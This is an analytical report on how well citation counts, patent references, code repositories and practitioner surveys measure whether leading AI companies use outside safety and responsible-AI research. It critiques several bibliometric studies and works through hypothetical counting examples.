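Most research on leading companies counts how often others cite their work. The argument for uptake depends on what the companies themselves cite, and these counts are no evidence of that.

Strauss and colleagues drew their 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained one of 23 terms, such as "bias", "alignment" or "evaluation", and then had a language model check them. The companies produced 383 of these papers and the universities 795, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The table gives their figures for all generative AI research, with each institution credited only for its share of a paper's authors.

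| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies' lead is too large to be an accident, but the averages for individual companies depend heavily on which papers are counted. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total by 73% and its average from 278 to about 470. They also collected papers differently for different companies. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they collected all the research on the companies' websites, including research blog posts. For the others, they searched the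 OpenAlex database for terms such as "language model", and they did not collect papers from Meta's website.

They had to visit Anthropic's website because OpenAlex contained none of its papers. An analyst who searched that database for citations by Anthropic would have found none and might have concluded that the company ignores outside research.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) sorted 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences by the funders acknowledged in each paper.

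| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Share reported as highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4% |
| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 2% |

Medians are the fairest comparison here, and the median for industry-funded papers is about twice that for papers with public or non-profit funding. The percentages in the last column exaggerate the gap. They match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, so the threshold for counting as highly cited differed by group. It was 570 citations for industry-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones. Gnewuch and Ruas also say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correlation they report, 0.133, corresponds to less than 2%.

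"Big Tech" is a loose label for the first group, because it includes any funder that is neither public nor non-profit. The table also groups papers by funding rather than authorship. A paper by Google employees who thank no funder would probably fall in the last row. A paper by a professor with a Google grant belongs in the first, so a citation from an industry-funded paper may come from someone who has never worked for a company.

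In most studies that classify papers by authorship, company papers attract more citations. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, found this for AI papers from the previous decade, and found that papers with company authors also got considerably more attention online. They mention an earlier study of 15,000 conference papers from 2004 to 2016 that found no such advantage, and suggest that citation habits may have changed since. The online attention is a reason for caution, since some of the extra citations could come from publicity.

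Company authors are prominent in responsible AI too. Ahmed and colleagues looked at the 50 most-cited papers from the three ethics conferences between 2018 and 2022. Half had at least one industry author, compared with about 20% to 23% of all papers at these conferences in those years. Six of the 50 had only industry authors. Google had authors on ten of the papers and Microsoft on nine. Industry's larger share of the top 50 may mean that companies do better research, or that they publish only their best, which Ahmed and colleagues think plausible.

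There is less evidence about what companies cite. Ahmed and colleagues report that firms' responsible AI research builds on academic work, and that firms tend to publish on certain topics after academics have introduced them. These findings support the second step of the argument and, to some extent, the third. But they concern the firms' responsible AI researchers, the employees most likely to read such work.

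### Companies citing themselves

When a leading company cites one of those 50 papers, its own staff may well have written the paper. Such a citation can be excellent evidence of use, because teams that release models often build on safety methods their colleagues developed. But it doesn't show that outside research reached the company, which is usually what a funder or university wants to know.

Removing self-citations requires comparing both institutions and authors, because people change employers. Fortune (2026), citing the research firm Zeki, reported that 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months had gone to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If a researcher who moved to Anthropic cites her own DeepMind paper, a check that compares only institutions would count this as Anthropic taking up DeepMind's research. Comparing authors would catch this self-citation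 but would miss a DeepMind team citing a different DeepMind team.

Even two separate institutions may not be fully independent. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a field in which researchers at companies and non-profits share offices, funders and friends. The founder of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, came from a leading AI company, as did several of its researchers. When researchers at a laboratory cite METR, they may have learned of the work from a former colleague. They may also use it, but the citation is weak evidence of whether a paper by someone they did not know would have reached them.

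Gnewuch and Ruas measured a broader kind of inward citation, which they call insularity. They took the share of references in industry-funded papers that go to other industry-funded papers and subtracted the average share for all three funding groups. The difference was 2 percentage points, so if the average were 10%, industry-funded papers would make 12% of their references to one another.

That preference is small, and publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each favoured their own kind more strongly. The results therefore don't fit the title's "greater insularity" or the abstract's statement that industry-funded papers cite "predominantly" each other. The figures also group hundreds of funders together, so they don't show how often Google cites Google, which an analyst has to work out from the reference lists.

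### From the research team to the product

The fourth step assumes that what a company's researchers know reaches the people who build its products. How much of it does varies between companies and over time. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the commercial side, and that the company had room for research with no obvious commercial use. A citation in a paper from such a team shows little more than that a researcher at OpenAI knew the cited work. Transformer also reports that some company employees have little more access to the most advanced models than academics do.

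Ethics researchers have had particular trouble. Ahmed and colleagues cite interview evidence that employees who cared about ethical problems met obstacles because their firms put product launches first. They also cite news reports from 2023 that some AI companies had cut their responsible AI teams. Those teams' papers and their references remain in the databases after their authors leave.

Strauss and colleagues say that corporate research teams have become tightly integrated with product teams, and suggest that DeepMind has shifted from pure research towards work on Google's Gemini models. They also found that the companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and testing, and they credit applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. A company's citation of an outside paper on training models to follow instructions is therefore more likely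 to relate to a product than its citation of a paper on AI's environmental impact, a subject that Ahmed and colleagues found less often in industry papers than in academic ones.

An analyst can sometimes check the connection directly by comparing the citing paper's author list with the contributors named in a model's technical report. Anyone on both lists had at least some part in building the model.

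### Research that companies keep to themselves

Companies with closer ties between research and products also have more reason to keep their research secret. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to convince several staff members before publishing. One DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the Google research behind today's language models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites the same report as saying that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

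Transformer describes similar pressure at OpenAI. A former employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for anything unflattering, and said that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets.

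Much of this evidence comes from anonymous staff, but publication counts are consistent with it. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of public papers on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The fall predates the news of the embargo, and they suggest that DeepMind's move towards product work also contributed. Output also fell at Microsoft and three of the universities, so part of the decline may be unrelated to secrecy.

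An embargo by itself only delays citations. Suppose a university publishes a safety paper in January 2024, and a DeepMind team tests the method and finishes its own paper in September 2025. With a six-month embargo, the citation appears in March 2026. A two-year count that closed in January 2026 would miss it, but a later count would include it.

Waiting does not reveal citations in papers that a company never releases, and those papers may matter most for safety research. If an outside paper exposed a flaw in one of Google's models and a DeepMind team reproduced and fixed it, the team's paper would make Google's model look bad. DeepMind has reportedly held back work of this kind. Outside research that criticizes a company's models could therefore have more influence per company citation than research that flatters them.

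Some safeguards in everyday use are almost absent from the research literature. Companies filter what users type and what models reply, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection. Because very few company papers could cite university research on filters, the researchers should expect a low count whether or not engineers use their methods.

Secrecy can also make safety research look more influential than it is. The reported embargo covers strategically sensitive papers, which are more likely to be about improving models than about ethics. Suppose a company's researchers write 80 capabilities papers and 20 safety papers each year, with 50 references in each. If 2% of the references in the capabilities papers and 40% of those in the safety papers are to safety research, it receives 480 of 5,000 references, or 9.6%. If the company then withholds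 60 of the capabilities papers, safety research receives 420 of the 2,000 published references, or 21%, even though the researchers read and cited the same things as before.

### Publishing for reputation and regulators

Companies can publish safety and ethics research for reasons that have little to do with their products. Ahmed and colleagues mention a 2026 working paper by Ahmed, Polidoro and Das, *Scientific publications as proactive regulatory strategy*, which draws on evidence from responsible AI and the European data protection law GDPR. In Ahmed and colleagues' summary, the working paper's analysis of patent citations suggests that firms' responsible AI papers may serve regulatory or reputational purposes instead of directly informing products. If so, the references in those papers show what a company wants regulators and the public to associate with it.

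Recruitment is another motive. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) compared the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms with the firms' job advertisements, publications and patents. They argue that firms commit to such principles partly because they compete for AI scientists, who tend to favour responsible practices. They studied published principles, but the freedom to publish papers seems to attract researchers too. Fortune reports that researchers at Zeki think DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have made it less attractive to AI researchers. A company might therefore let its staff publish on ethics mainly to keep them.

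The papers still have some value as evidence, because a firm that fears a regulator may have to change its system as well as write about it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, lists four main arguments that practitioners say could persuade their teams or leaders to support responsible AI work: reputation, compliance with regulation, making the work easier, and demand from users. The review also reports warnings that relying too much on profit as a reason could reduce the work to branding. A firm's concern about reputation or regulation is a reason to check whether its product changed, but it doesn't show that it did.

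### Deciding which papers belong to a company

Before counting a company's citations, an analyst has to decide which papers are the company's. In the public tracker of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, Google DeepMind has 42 papers if only those it led are counted, and 107 if every paper with a DeepMind author is counted. MATS (48) and the Canadian institute Mila (46) rank first and second on the first count, while the three biggest AI companies stand out on the second, with OpenAI at 74 and Anthropic at 51. The tracker's makers acknowledge that they credited non-profit and academic groups with leading papers more readily than companies, so the first ranking favours MATS and Mila.

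Ahmed and colleagues normally count a paper as industry research if any author has an industry affiliation. As a check, they also calculate an author-weighted affiliation count, or AWA, which gives every author an equal share of the paper and then splits each share between that author's affiliations:

AWA = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (âᵢ ÷ aᵢ) over all n authors

Here n is the number of authors, aᵢ is the number of affiliations that author i lists, and âᵢ is the number of those that are companies. Strauss and colleagues also give authors equal shares, but assign each author to a single institution. If an author lists several, Strauss and colleagues choose one of the eleven institutions in their study where possible.

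A hypothetical paper has four authors. The first author, who led the work, and the last author are at a university outside the eleven. The second works at Google, and the third lists both Google and the university as affiliations.

| Counting rule | Google's credit |
|---|---|
| Any author at the company | 1 |
| Company led the paper | 0 |
| Author-weighted count: (0 + 1 + ½ + 0) ÷ 4 | 0.375 |
| One institution per author, with the eleven first | 0.5 |

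The right counting rule depends on the question. If the question is whether anyone at Google knows a cited paper, it is reasonable to count every citing paper with at least one Google author, because one person is enough. To learn whether Google chose to build on the cited paper, the analyst should look at work that Google led. Fractional counts are best for comparing total output, since they stop a company from getting full credit for a large collaboration, but they don't measure whether or how much the company uses the cited paper.

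A finding deserves more trust when it holds under several counting rules. When Ahmed and colleagues used the weighted count, they still found that industry's share of responsible AI research had stayed about the same while its share of conventional AI research had doubled.

### From 200 laboratory citations to three uses

Suppose a university team publishes a method for detecting reward hacking, with one co-author from a company called Lab A. A few years later, an analyst counts as "leading" the five laboratories whose models have the most users, and finds 200 citing papers in a database with at least one author from any of the five. The team's university announces that "leading AI labs have cited the method 200 times".

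| Check | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an author at one of the five laboratories | – | 200 |
| Merge preprints with their published versions | 20 | 180 |
| Keep papers that a laboratory led | 60 | 120 |
| Remove papers from Lab A and papers that share an author with the cited paper | 30 | 90 |
| Keep papers that use or extend the method | 77 | 13 |
| Keep papers about a system that the laboratory released | 10 | 3 |

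For the fifth row, the analyst reads the citing passages, which leaves 13 of the 90 papers. That is about 14%, close to the share of important citations that Valenzuela and colleagues found in computational linguistics. Ten of the 13 try the method on small models built for research. The other three describe tests that a laboratory ran on a model before releasing it. If two of those three come from the same laboratory, the 200 citations contain independent evidence that two companies used the method on a model they released.

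That claim is much smaller than the university's but far better, because anyone can look up the three papers and see what the laboratories did. A rival method with only 25 laboratory citations would have a stronger record of use if six of them passed every check.

Some of the removals are debatable. In some of the 60 university-led papers, a laboratory co-author may have run the method on the company's own model, so those papers are also worth searching for released systems. The 30 papers in the fourth row may include real uses at Lab A, which the analyst should report separately as use by a company that helped develop the method. The count of three is a minimum, because the laboratories may have used the method in unpublished work.

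Reading a sample of the 90 papers saves time, but an analyst who read 30 at random would miss all three papers about released systems 29% of the time. A safer approach is to begin with the laboratories' technical reports and system cards, where uses in released systems are most likely to appear, and sample only from the rest.

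## Counting patents and code repositories

Companies hold back many of their research papers, but they publish patents and code repositories, which seem closer to their products. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. A code repository is an online folder that holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. Researchers have linked both to papers on responsible AI to estimate how much of that research companies use.

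### Why patents and code seem closer to products

Citing a safety paper in another paper is free, but a patent costs money to obtain and maintain, so a company usually applies for one only if it thinks an invention is worth protecting. The application must also describe something useful in enough detail for a specialist to build it. Code can be even closer to a product because an engineer can run it.

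Ahmed and colleagues reason that a company that builds responsible AI research into its products will probably cite the research in its patents. Their example is an IBM patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots. It cites several responsible AI papers, including an AIES conference paper on the ethics of dialogue systems. The research plausibly informed the invention, but the citations don't show that IBM ever put the invention in a product. Companies leave many patented inventions unused, and many code repositories hold experiments that nobody has run since the accompanying paper came out.

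### Who adds references to a patent

In the United States, applicants must tell the patent office about any earlier work they know of that could affect whether their invention qualifies for a patent. If they deliberately hide something important, a court can refuse to enforce the patent. Their lawyers therefore have reason to list anything that might be relevant, including papers the inventors have never read. A patent examiner then searches for more and can add references.

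Suppose a company applies for a patent on a program that checks hiring software for bias. The examiner finds a university paper that describes a similar check and rejects the application because the idea isn't new. The company narrows its claim to a version that runs while the software is in use, and the examiner grants the patent. The patent lists the paper, although the inventors may have first heard of it from the examiner. The reference would be much better evidence that they used the paper if they had described its method as the starting point for their own.

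An analyst can learn more by separating references added by inventors from those added by examiners, and by reading the passages in the patent that discuss each paper. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Septiandri and colleagues did this. Septiandri and colleagues tried to sort citations by purpose, using words such as "extension" and "use", but stopped because they had no reliable labels to test the method against and the early results were poor.

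### Matching patents to papers

Patents don't cite papers in a standard format, so researchers need software to identify which papers they cite. Ahmed and colleagues used Reliance on Science, an existing dataset of 32.7 million references to research papers from 2.9 million US patents. They looked up each paper by its DOI, which misses papers that have none. Gender Shades, for example, appeared in a proceedings series that doesn't assign DOIs, so their method would probably miss a patent that cites it. The same series publishes a lot of conventional machine learning research, so the problem affects both sides of their comparison.

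Septiandri and colleagues matched titles and authors instead. Their software extracted the title from each reference, turned it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for papers with nearly identical numbers. It then compared the authors' names and accepted a match if they were more than 80% similar. If a patent got one of the ten letters in "Buolamwini" wrong, the names would still be about 90% similar, so the software would accept the match. They acknowledge that the method may miss some references.

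### How often patents cite responsible AI papers

Ahmed and colleagues counted the papers from 2010 to 2022 that at least one US patent had cited. They then repeated the count with a separate set of 141,770 AI patents. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Citing patents | Authors of the papers | Responsible AI papers cited | Conventional AI papers cited | Responsible AI papers per 100 conventional |
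|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US patents | Companies | 88 | 7,532 | 1.2 |
| All US patents | Universities | 396 | 15,236 | 2.6 |
| AI patents | Companies | 3 | 1,438 | 0.2 |
| AI patents | Universities | 17 | 1,949 | 0.9 |

246 patents cited the 88 company papers, and 983 cited the 396 university papers. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that "industry patents" rarely draw on responsible AI research, but their method covers all US patents, including those filed by universities.

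They counted company and university papers separately because companies tend to cite industry research, especially their own, more than other research in their patents. Some of the 88 company papers may therefore appear in the table only because a company cited its own work. The university figures are better evidence of whether outside research reaches companies.

### Allowing for the size of the field

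The table makes responsible AI research look neglected, since patents cited 38 conventional university papers for every responsible AI one. But there were also far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. A fair test compares the share of each group that patents cited:

relative rate = (responsible AI papers cited ÷ responsible AI papers published) ÷ (conventional papers cited ÷ conventional papers published)

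A result of 1 means that patents cite both kinds of paper at the same rate. The study's main text doesn't give the total number of conventional AI papers, so we can't calculate the rate for them. But patents cited 2.6 responsible AI papers from universities for every 100 conventional ones, so they under-cited responsible AI if universities published more than that per 100 and over-cited it if they published fewer.

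Ahmed and colleagues' graphs include a reference line at 2.5 responsible AI papers per 100 conventional ones, but they don't present it as the universities' average. If the average were close to 2.5, the relative rate would be about 1.04 and there would be no gap.

The study's other figures allow a rough check. Its classifier found 10,408 responsible AI papers with only university authors, and 396 is 3.8% of that number. At 2.5 responsible AI papers per 100 conventional ones, there would be about 416,000 conventional papers, of which patents cited 3.7%. Patents cited 2.9% of the study's university papers across all subjects.

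The 3.8% is probably too high. The 396 cited papers may include some that universities wrote with companies, and others that the researchers found by keyword rather than with the classifier. Ahmed and colleagues checked the cited papers by hand and report that the keywords caused a slight overcount. If we count all 30,326 university papers that they added by keyword as responsible AI research, the share falls to about 1%, which would mean that patents cited conventional papers nearly four times as often. The 1% is too low, because the keywords also pick up many irrelevant papers. The published numbers are therefore consistent with either a sizeable gap or no gap.

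A gap is more likely for company papers, but it is just as hard to measure. If companies published 2.5 responsible AI papers per 100 conventional ones, and patents cited both kinds at the same rate, patents would have cited about 188 responsible AI papers from companies, more than twice the actual 88. But the study also found that leading firms publish proportionally less responsible AI research than universities do. If the ratio for companies were only 1.2 per 100, the gap would disappear.

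Septiandri and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that any gap is modest. Patents had cited 5.6% of the responsible AI papers they studied, all published from 2015 onwards. In the larger study by some of the same researchers, patents had cited about 7% of computing papers going back to 1980, most of which had been available to cite for much longer. The comparison is rough because the smaller study excluded papers with few citations.

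Ahmed and colleagues are right that patents cite very few responsible AI papers, but their figures don't show that companies pass over responsible AI research in favour of other AI research. The small number of citations may mostly reflect how small the field was.

### The AI patents end too early

The AI patents seem to show a clearer gap. At 2.5 per 100, they would have cited about 36 responsible AI papers from companies and 49 from universities, but they cited 3 and 17. But these patents end in 2018, the first year from which Ahmed and colleagues sample the responsible AI conferences. If 2018 is the grant year, most of them were filed by 2016, before those conferences existed.

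The reference line of 2.5 per 100 covers papers up to 2022, but a fair comparison would use only papers published early enough for these patents to cite. If universities had published 0.9 responsible AI papers per 100 conventional ones by then, the 17 citations would be exactly what we should expect. The result is very weak evidence of whether companies used research from FAccT or AIES, because almost none of it was available in time.

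The larger set of patents runs to 2022 but has a similar limitation, because patents granted that year were typically filed around 2020, before companies released chatbots trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Neither set can show whether companies have used the safety research behind today's systems.

### Which responsible AI papers reach patents and repositories

Septiandri and colleagues looked at code as well as patents. They counted a paper as having reached a repository if the website Papers With Code linked it to at least one GitHub repository. Of their 1,747 papers, 97 (5.6%) had reached a patent and 860 (49%) a repository.

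| Topic | Papers | Reached a patent | Reached a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |

The table is identical in the preprint and the published version. In both, the numbers in the text differ slightly from the table for three topics (fairness, privacy and sustainability), such as 111 sustainability papers instead of 115, but the differences are too small to matter.

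Septiandri and colleagues conclude that papers cited in patents concentrate on sustainability and privacy, while those cited in code repositories concentrate on explainability, and they suggest that academics should align their priorities with industry's needs. The evidence for this pattern is thin. Sustainability has the highest share in patents, but that share rests on nine papers, and with three fewer it would drop to 5.2%, below explainability. One of the nine is "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a paper on the cost of maintaining machine learning software. It fits their definition of sustainability, which includes a system's long-term viability, but a patent that cites it may have nothing to do with ethics or the environment.

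The published version also reports that 16.9% of computer vision papers and 18.7% of language-processing papers had reached a patent or a repository, and it describes the rates for responsible AI as lower. But by its own figures, 894 of the 1,747 responsible AI papers, or 51%, had reached at least one, counting the 63 that reached both only once. The rate for responsible AI is lower only if we count patents alone, so the comparison isn't evidence that the field lags behind.

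### Are papers in patents really more cited?

Septiandri and colleagues' main finding is that the few papers cited in patents are also highly cited by other papers. Based on the totals in their table, these 97 papers averaged 329 academic citations, compared with 33 for the other 1,650, and received 37% of the total.

The study left out papers with fewer citations than years since publication. This probably shrinks the difference in averages rather than creating it. Suppose the rule removed 500 papers with two citations each, and patents had cited five of them. Putting them back would lower the average citation count from 329 to 313 for papers cited in patents, and from 33 to 26 for the others. The first average would then be 12 times the second, instead of 10 times.

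The rule affects other conclusions more. In the same example, the share of papers reaching patents falls from 5.6% to 4.5%, so the published share is probably too high. The rule also leaves out any paper that inventors used but academics ignored. Such papers would be the best evidence that citation counts can miss uptake, and we can't estimate how common they are from a study that excludes them.

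Academic and patent citations would tend to rise together even if neither affected the other, because older papers have had longer to collect both. A paper from 2015, for example, had seven more years than one from 2022. Fame could also link the two, because a lawyer or examiner looking for earlier work will find a well-known paper more easily. Comparing papers from the same year and topic would control for age but not for fame.

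### What patents leave out

Much of what safety and ethics researchers recommend is hard or impossible to patent. US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, so a mathematical definition of fairness doesn't qualify by itself. A company that publishes model cards, hires outside testers or decides not to release a dangerous model may be acting on research, but it usually has no invention to patent.

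Companies also have reasons not to patent inventions that would qualify. A patent makes the invention public, so a company may keep a method for detecting misuse secret, especially if publishing it would help people evade it. This secrecy makes research look less used than it is. Other companies file patents defensively, to discourage rivals from suing them, without planning to use the inventions, and this can make research look more used than it is.

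Changes in business strategy can also affect the count. Septiandri and colleagues mention that IBM stopped trying to lead in patents in 2020. IBM is among the companies whose patents most often cite responsible AI papers, so a later fall in those citations could come from IBM filing fewer patents, even if its engineers used the research as much as before.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that companies can't patent everything in responsible AI research and that patents don't always cite the work behind them. They reply that AI patents do cite recent academic papers on other subjects, so companies can build on university research. This reasonably answers the worry that university research takes too long to reach patents, but it doesn't address the fact that a new training method is easier to patent than a better way to consult the people an AI system affects.

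Ahmed and colleagues also list ways companies have adopted responsible AI without patents. Salesforce set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018 and had product teams work through the possible consequences of new features. SAP obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Ahmed and colleagues don't trace these practices to particular papers, so the practices are examples of adoption that patents don't capture, but not proof that research led to it.

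An analyst can sometimes learn more from what patents describe than from what they cite. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) examined patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the European Union introduced its data protection law, the GDPR, applicants with more business in the EU filed more patents on AI that needs less data and fewer on data-intensive AI. A count of references to privacy papers could have missed this shift. But the study points to regulation as the cause, so it doesn't show that engineers were following privacy research.

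### A comparison with software engineering

Software engineering researchers have faced the same question for longer. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, 2022) defines impact as the direct or indirect use of a study's output in an industrial tool, process, product or service. This definition is close to what this report calls uptake, and it includes processes that nobody would patent.

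One study examined 4,354 patents that cited 1,690 papers published in four leading outlets between 1975 and 2017. Because patents show only part of research's effect on practice, the study also sent a survey to 475 authors of the field's most cited and award-winning papers, and about 124 (26%) replied. The study concludes that researchers have given practitioners many tools, processes and methods, and have improved many existing products.

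This conclusion is more positive than the one Ahmed and colleagues reached, but the two studies asked different questions. Kotti and colleagues started with papers that patents had already cited and authors who were already successful, so they could describe impact but not how rare it is. Their respondents were also judging their own work. Comparing the two fields would require calculating the share of papers in each that patents cite, using papers of the same age.

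The survey also shows why some research did not spread, which patent records can't. The main obstacles were a lack of funding and solutions that cost more than they were worth to the people who would use them. A safety method could fail to spread for the same reasons. If a test for deceptive behaviour doubles the cost of releasing a model, engineers may know the paper well and still not use the test. A patent count can't distinguish them from engineers who have never heard of it.

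Kotti and colleagues also found that outlets aimed at practitioners seemed to have more impact than those aimed at researchers. If this is true of AI, a study that collects its papers from FAccT and AIES may miss some of the work that companies are most likely to use.

A study of two engineering departments at MIT found that patents accounted for less than 10% of the knowledge that passed from them to industry. Most of the professors never filed a patent. The study covered patents on the professors' own inventions, not patents that cite their papers, but it supports the view that most research reaches companies by other routes.

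### Whose code is in the repository?

Counting code repositories can capture some of the work that patent counts miss. Septiandri and colleagues found that 6 of Tsinghua University's 11 responsible AI papers were linked to a repository, while none were linked to a patent. But such a link doesn't show that anyone other than the paper's authors has used the research.

Many AI researchers publish the code for their experiments so others can check the results, and Papers With Code lists that code alongside the paper. The median paper on the site had one linked repository, which in most cases is probably the authors' own. The 49% therefore measures how many authors shared their code more than how many papers other people used. Septiandri and colleagues point out that authors often create repositories to demonstrate real-world impact.

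The way they collected the papers also raises the figure. They started with papers from leading conferences and journals, then added 57,754 papers because they had code on the site. Any responsible AI papers added this way were certain to count as having reached a repository. If 300 of the 860 papers with repositories were in the collection only for this reason, then without them 560 of the remaining 1,447 papers would have a repository, or 39%.

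### Counting reuse by others

A better measure would leave out the authors' own repositories and look for other people using the code or method. GitHub and similar sites offer several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stars, which work like bookmarks | People noticed the code | Publicity can bring in thousands |
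| Forks, which are copies of a repository | Someone may want to change the code | Many people never touch their copy |
| Other projects that need the code to run | Developers built on it | The projects may be coursework or abandoned |
| Comments in other code that name the paper | A programmer used its method | Most programmers don't record their sources |
| Bug reports from company engineers | Someone at the company ran the code | They may have run it only for research |

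Suppose 49 out of 100 safety papers have a linked repository. An analyst removes the authors' own code unless another project depends on it, which leaves 12 papers. For eight of them, the only other users are researchers comparing methods for a new paper. For the other four, companies maintain software that includes the code or method, so 4% of the original 100 papers have evidence of practical use.

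Toolkits that collect many methods should be counted separately. AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, offers more than 70 measures of fairness along with methods for reducing bias. An engineer who runs one of them is using published research, but probably won't cite the paper or visit its repository. An analyst could trace each measure to the paper that proposed it, then search public code for projects that use the measure. This would credit papers whose own repositories nobody visits, and show which measures developers ignore.

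Even a careful count covers only public code. Companies keep most of the code for their commercial AI systems private, so an analyst can't see whether it includes a safety method from a paper. Public reuse is good evidence that developers found a method useful, but companies may also be using methods that no one has reused publicly.

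## Checking citations against what practitioners say and do

Practitioners know about uses of research that don't appear in patents or public code, so asking them is one way to check a citation count. Software engineering researchers have done this on a large scale at least twice. Both times, the papers that engineers found most relevant were no more likely than the others to be highly cited.

### Asking engineers to rate research

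Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann (2015), in *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research*, invited 3,000 randomly chosen Microsoft employees in technical roles to judge the research in 571 conference papers. Few engineers would read even one paper for a survey, so Lo summarized each in a few sentences. Each participant saw 40 random summaries and rated the research in each as essential, worthwhile, unimportant or unwise, or said they didn't understand it.

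The survey drew 17,913 ratings from 512 people. In 15% of the answers, people didn't understand the summary. Of the rest, 71% were "essential" or "worthwhile". Lo and colleagues then compared the ratings with Google Scholar citation counts. They used only papers from two conferences, held in 2009 and 2010, because newer papers had had less time to be cited.

Carver, Dieste and colleagues (2016), in *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of ESEM Research*, repeated the survey with papers from ESEM, a conference on empirical software engineering. They collected 9,941 ratings of 156 papers from 437 practitioners at Microsoft, the engineering company ABB and several other firms, and 67% of the ratings were positive. They used average citations per year to allow for the papers' different ages.

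Both studies used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the papers in the same order, −1 if in opposite orders, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Study | Rating compared with citations | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Share "essential" | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| Lo and colleagues | Share "essential" or "worthwhile" | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| Lo and colleagues | Share "unwise" | 0.04 | 0.73 |
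| Carver and colleagues | Share "essential" or "worthwhile" | 0.07 | 0.40 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. They rule out a strong link between citations and engineers' ratings, but not a weak one. Judging by the p-values, Lo and colleagues compared only about 80 papers. Even with Carver and colleagues' 156 papers, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.2.

It could be somewhat higher, because the ratings were noisy. Carver and colleagues wrote two summaries of many papers, or paired their own summary with one by the paper's authors, and the wording sometimes changed the ratings a lot. Two summaries of the same paper on pricing software projects ranked 9th and 302nd of roughly 310. All the papers had also passed peer review at established conferences, and citations might be better at separating them from work that no conference would accept.

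The papers that engineers and researchers disagreed about most suggest why the link is so weak. Lo and colleagues found that engineers liked a little-cited technique that detects memory leaks and shows developers where to fix them. Researchers preferred a study of whether the bug fixes in historical datasets are representative of all bug fixes, which matters far more to people who study bugs than to people who fix them. In the ESEM survey, the paper with the highest-rated summary, a study of whether unit testing is worth its cost, had no citations at all. The papers that researchers favoured included a tutorial on combining the results of earlier studies.

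In safety research, a paper on a new way to compare alignment methods could get hundreds of citations from people who develop such methods, while a paper on a cheaper way to filter harmful requests might interest mainly the few people who run filters.

Carver and colleagues also found that papers with at least one author from industry scored only slightly higher than other papers, and the difference was not significant. This is another reason not to treat a company affiliation as a sign that a paper is useful in practice.

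Neither survey measured use. Lo and colleagues left out adoption because it depends on factors outside the research, such as whether a working tool exists and whether colleagues would accept it. An engineer could therefore rate a leak detector as essential but never install one. *How do Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Requirements Engineering Research?* (2020), a later survey with a similar design, acknowledges that practical relevance can be judged only afterwards, by whether people adopted the ideas. The results also come from another field, so although they show that citations can be a poor guide to what practitioners value, the correlation could be different for AI safety papers.

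### The missing test in AI

No published study appears to have asked AI practitioners to rate safety or ethics papers and compared their ratings with citation counts. The closest tests in AI use peer reviewers' opinions, and their results conflict. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found essentially no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores and later citations for 414 papers accepted at the 2014 NeurIPS conference. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found correlations of 0.43 for accepted papers and 0.41 for rejected ones in a sample of 126 papers submitted to the ICLR conference.

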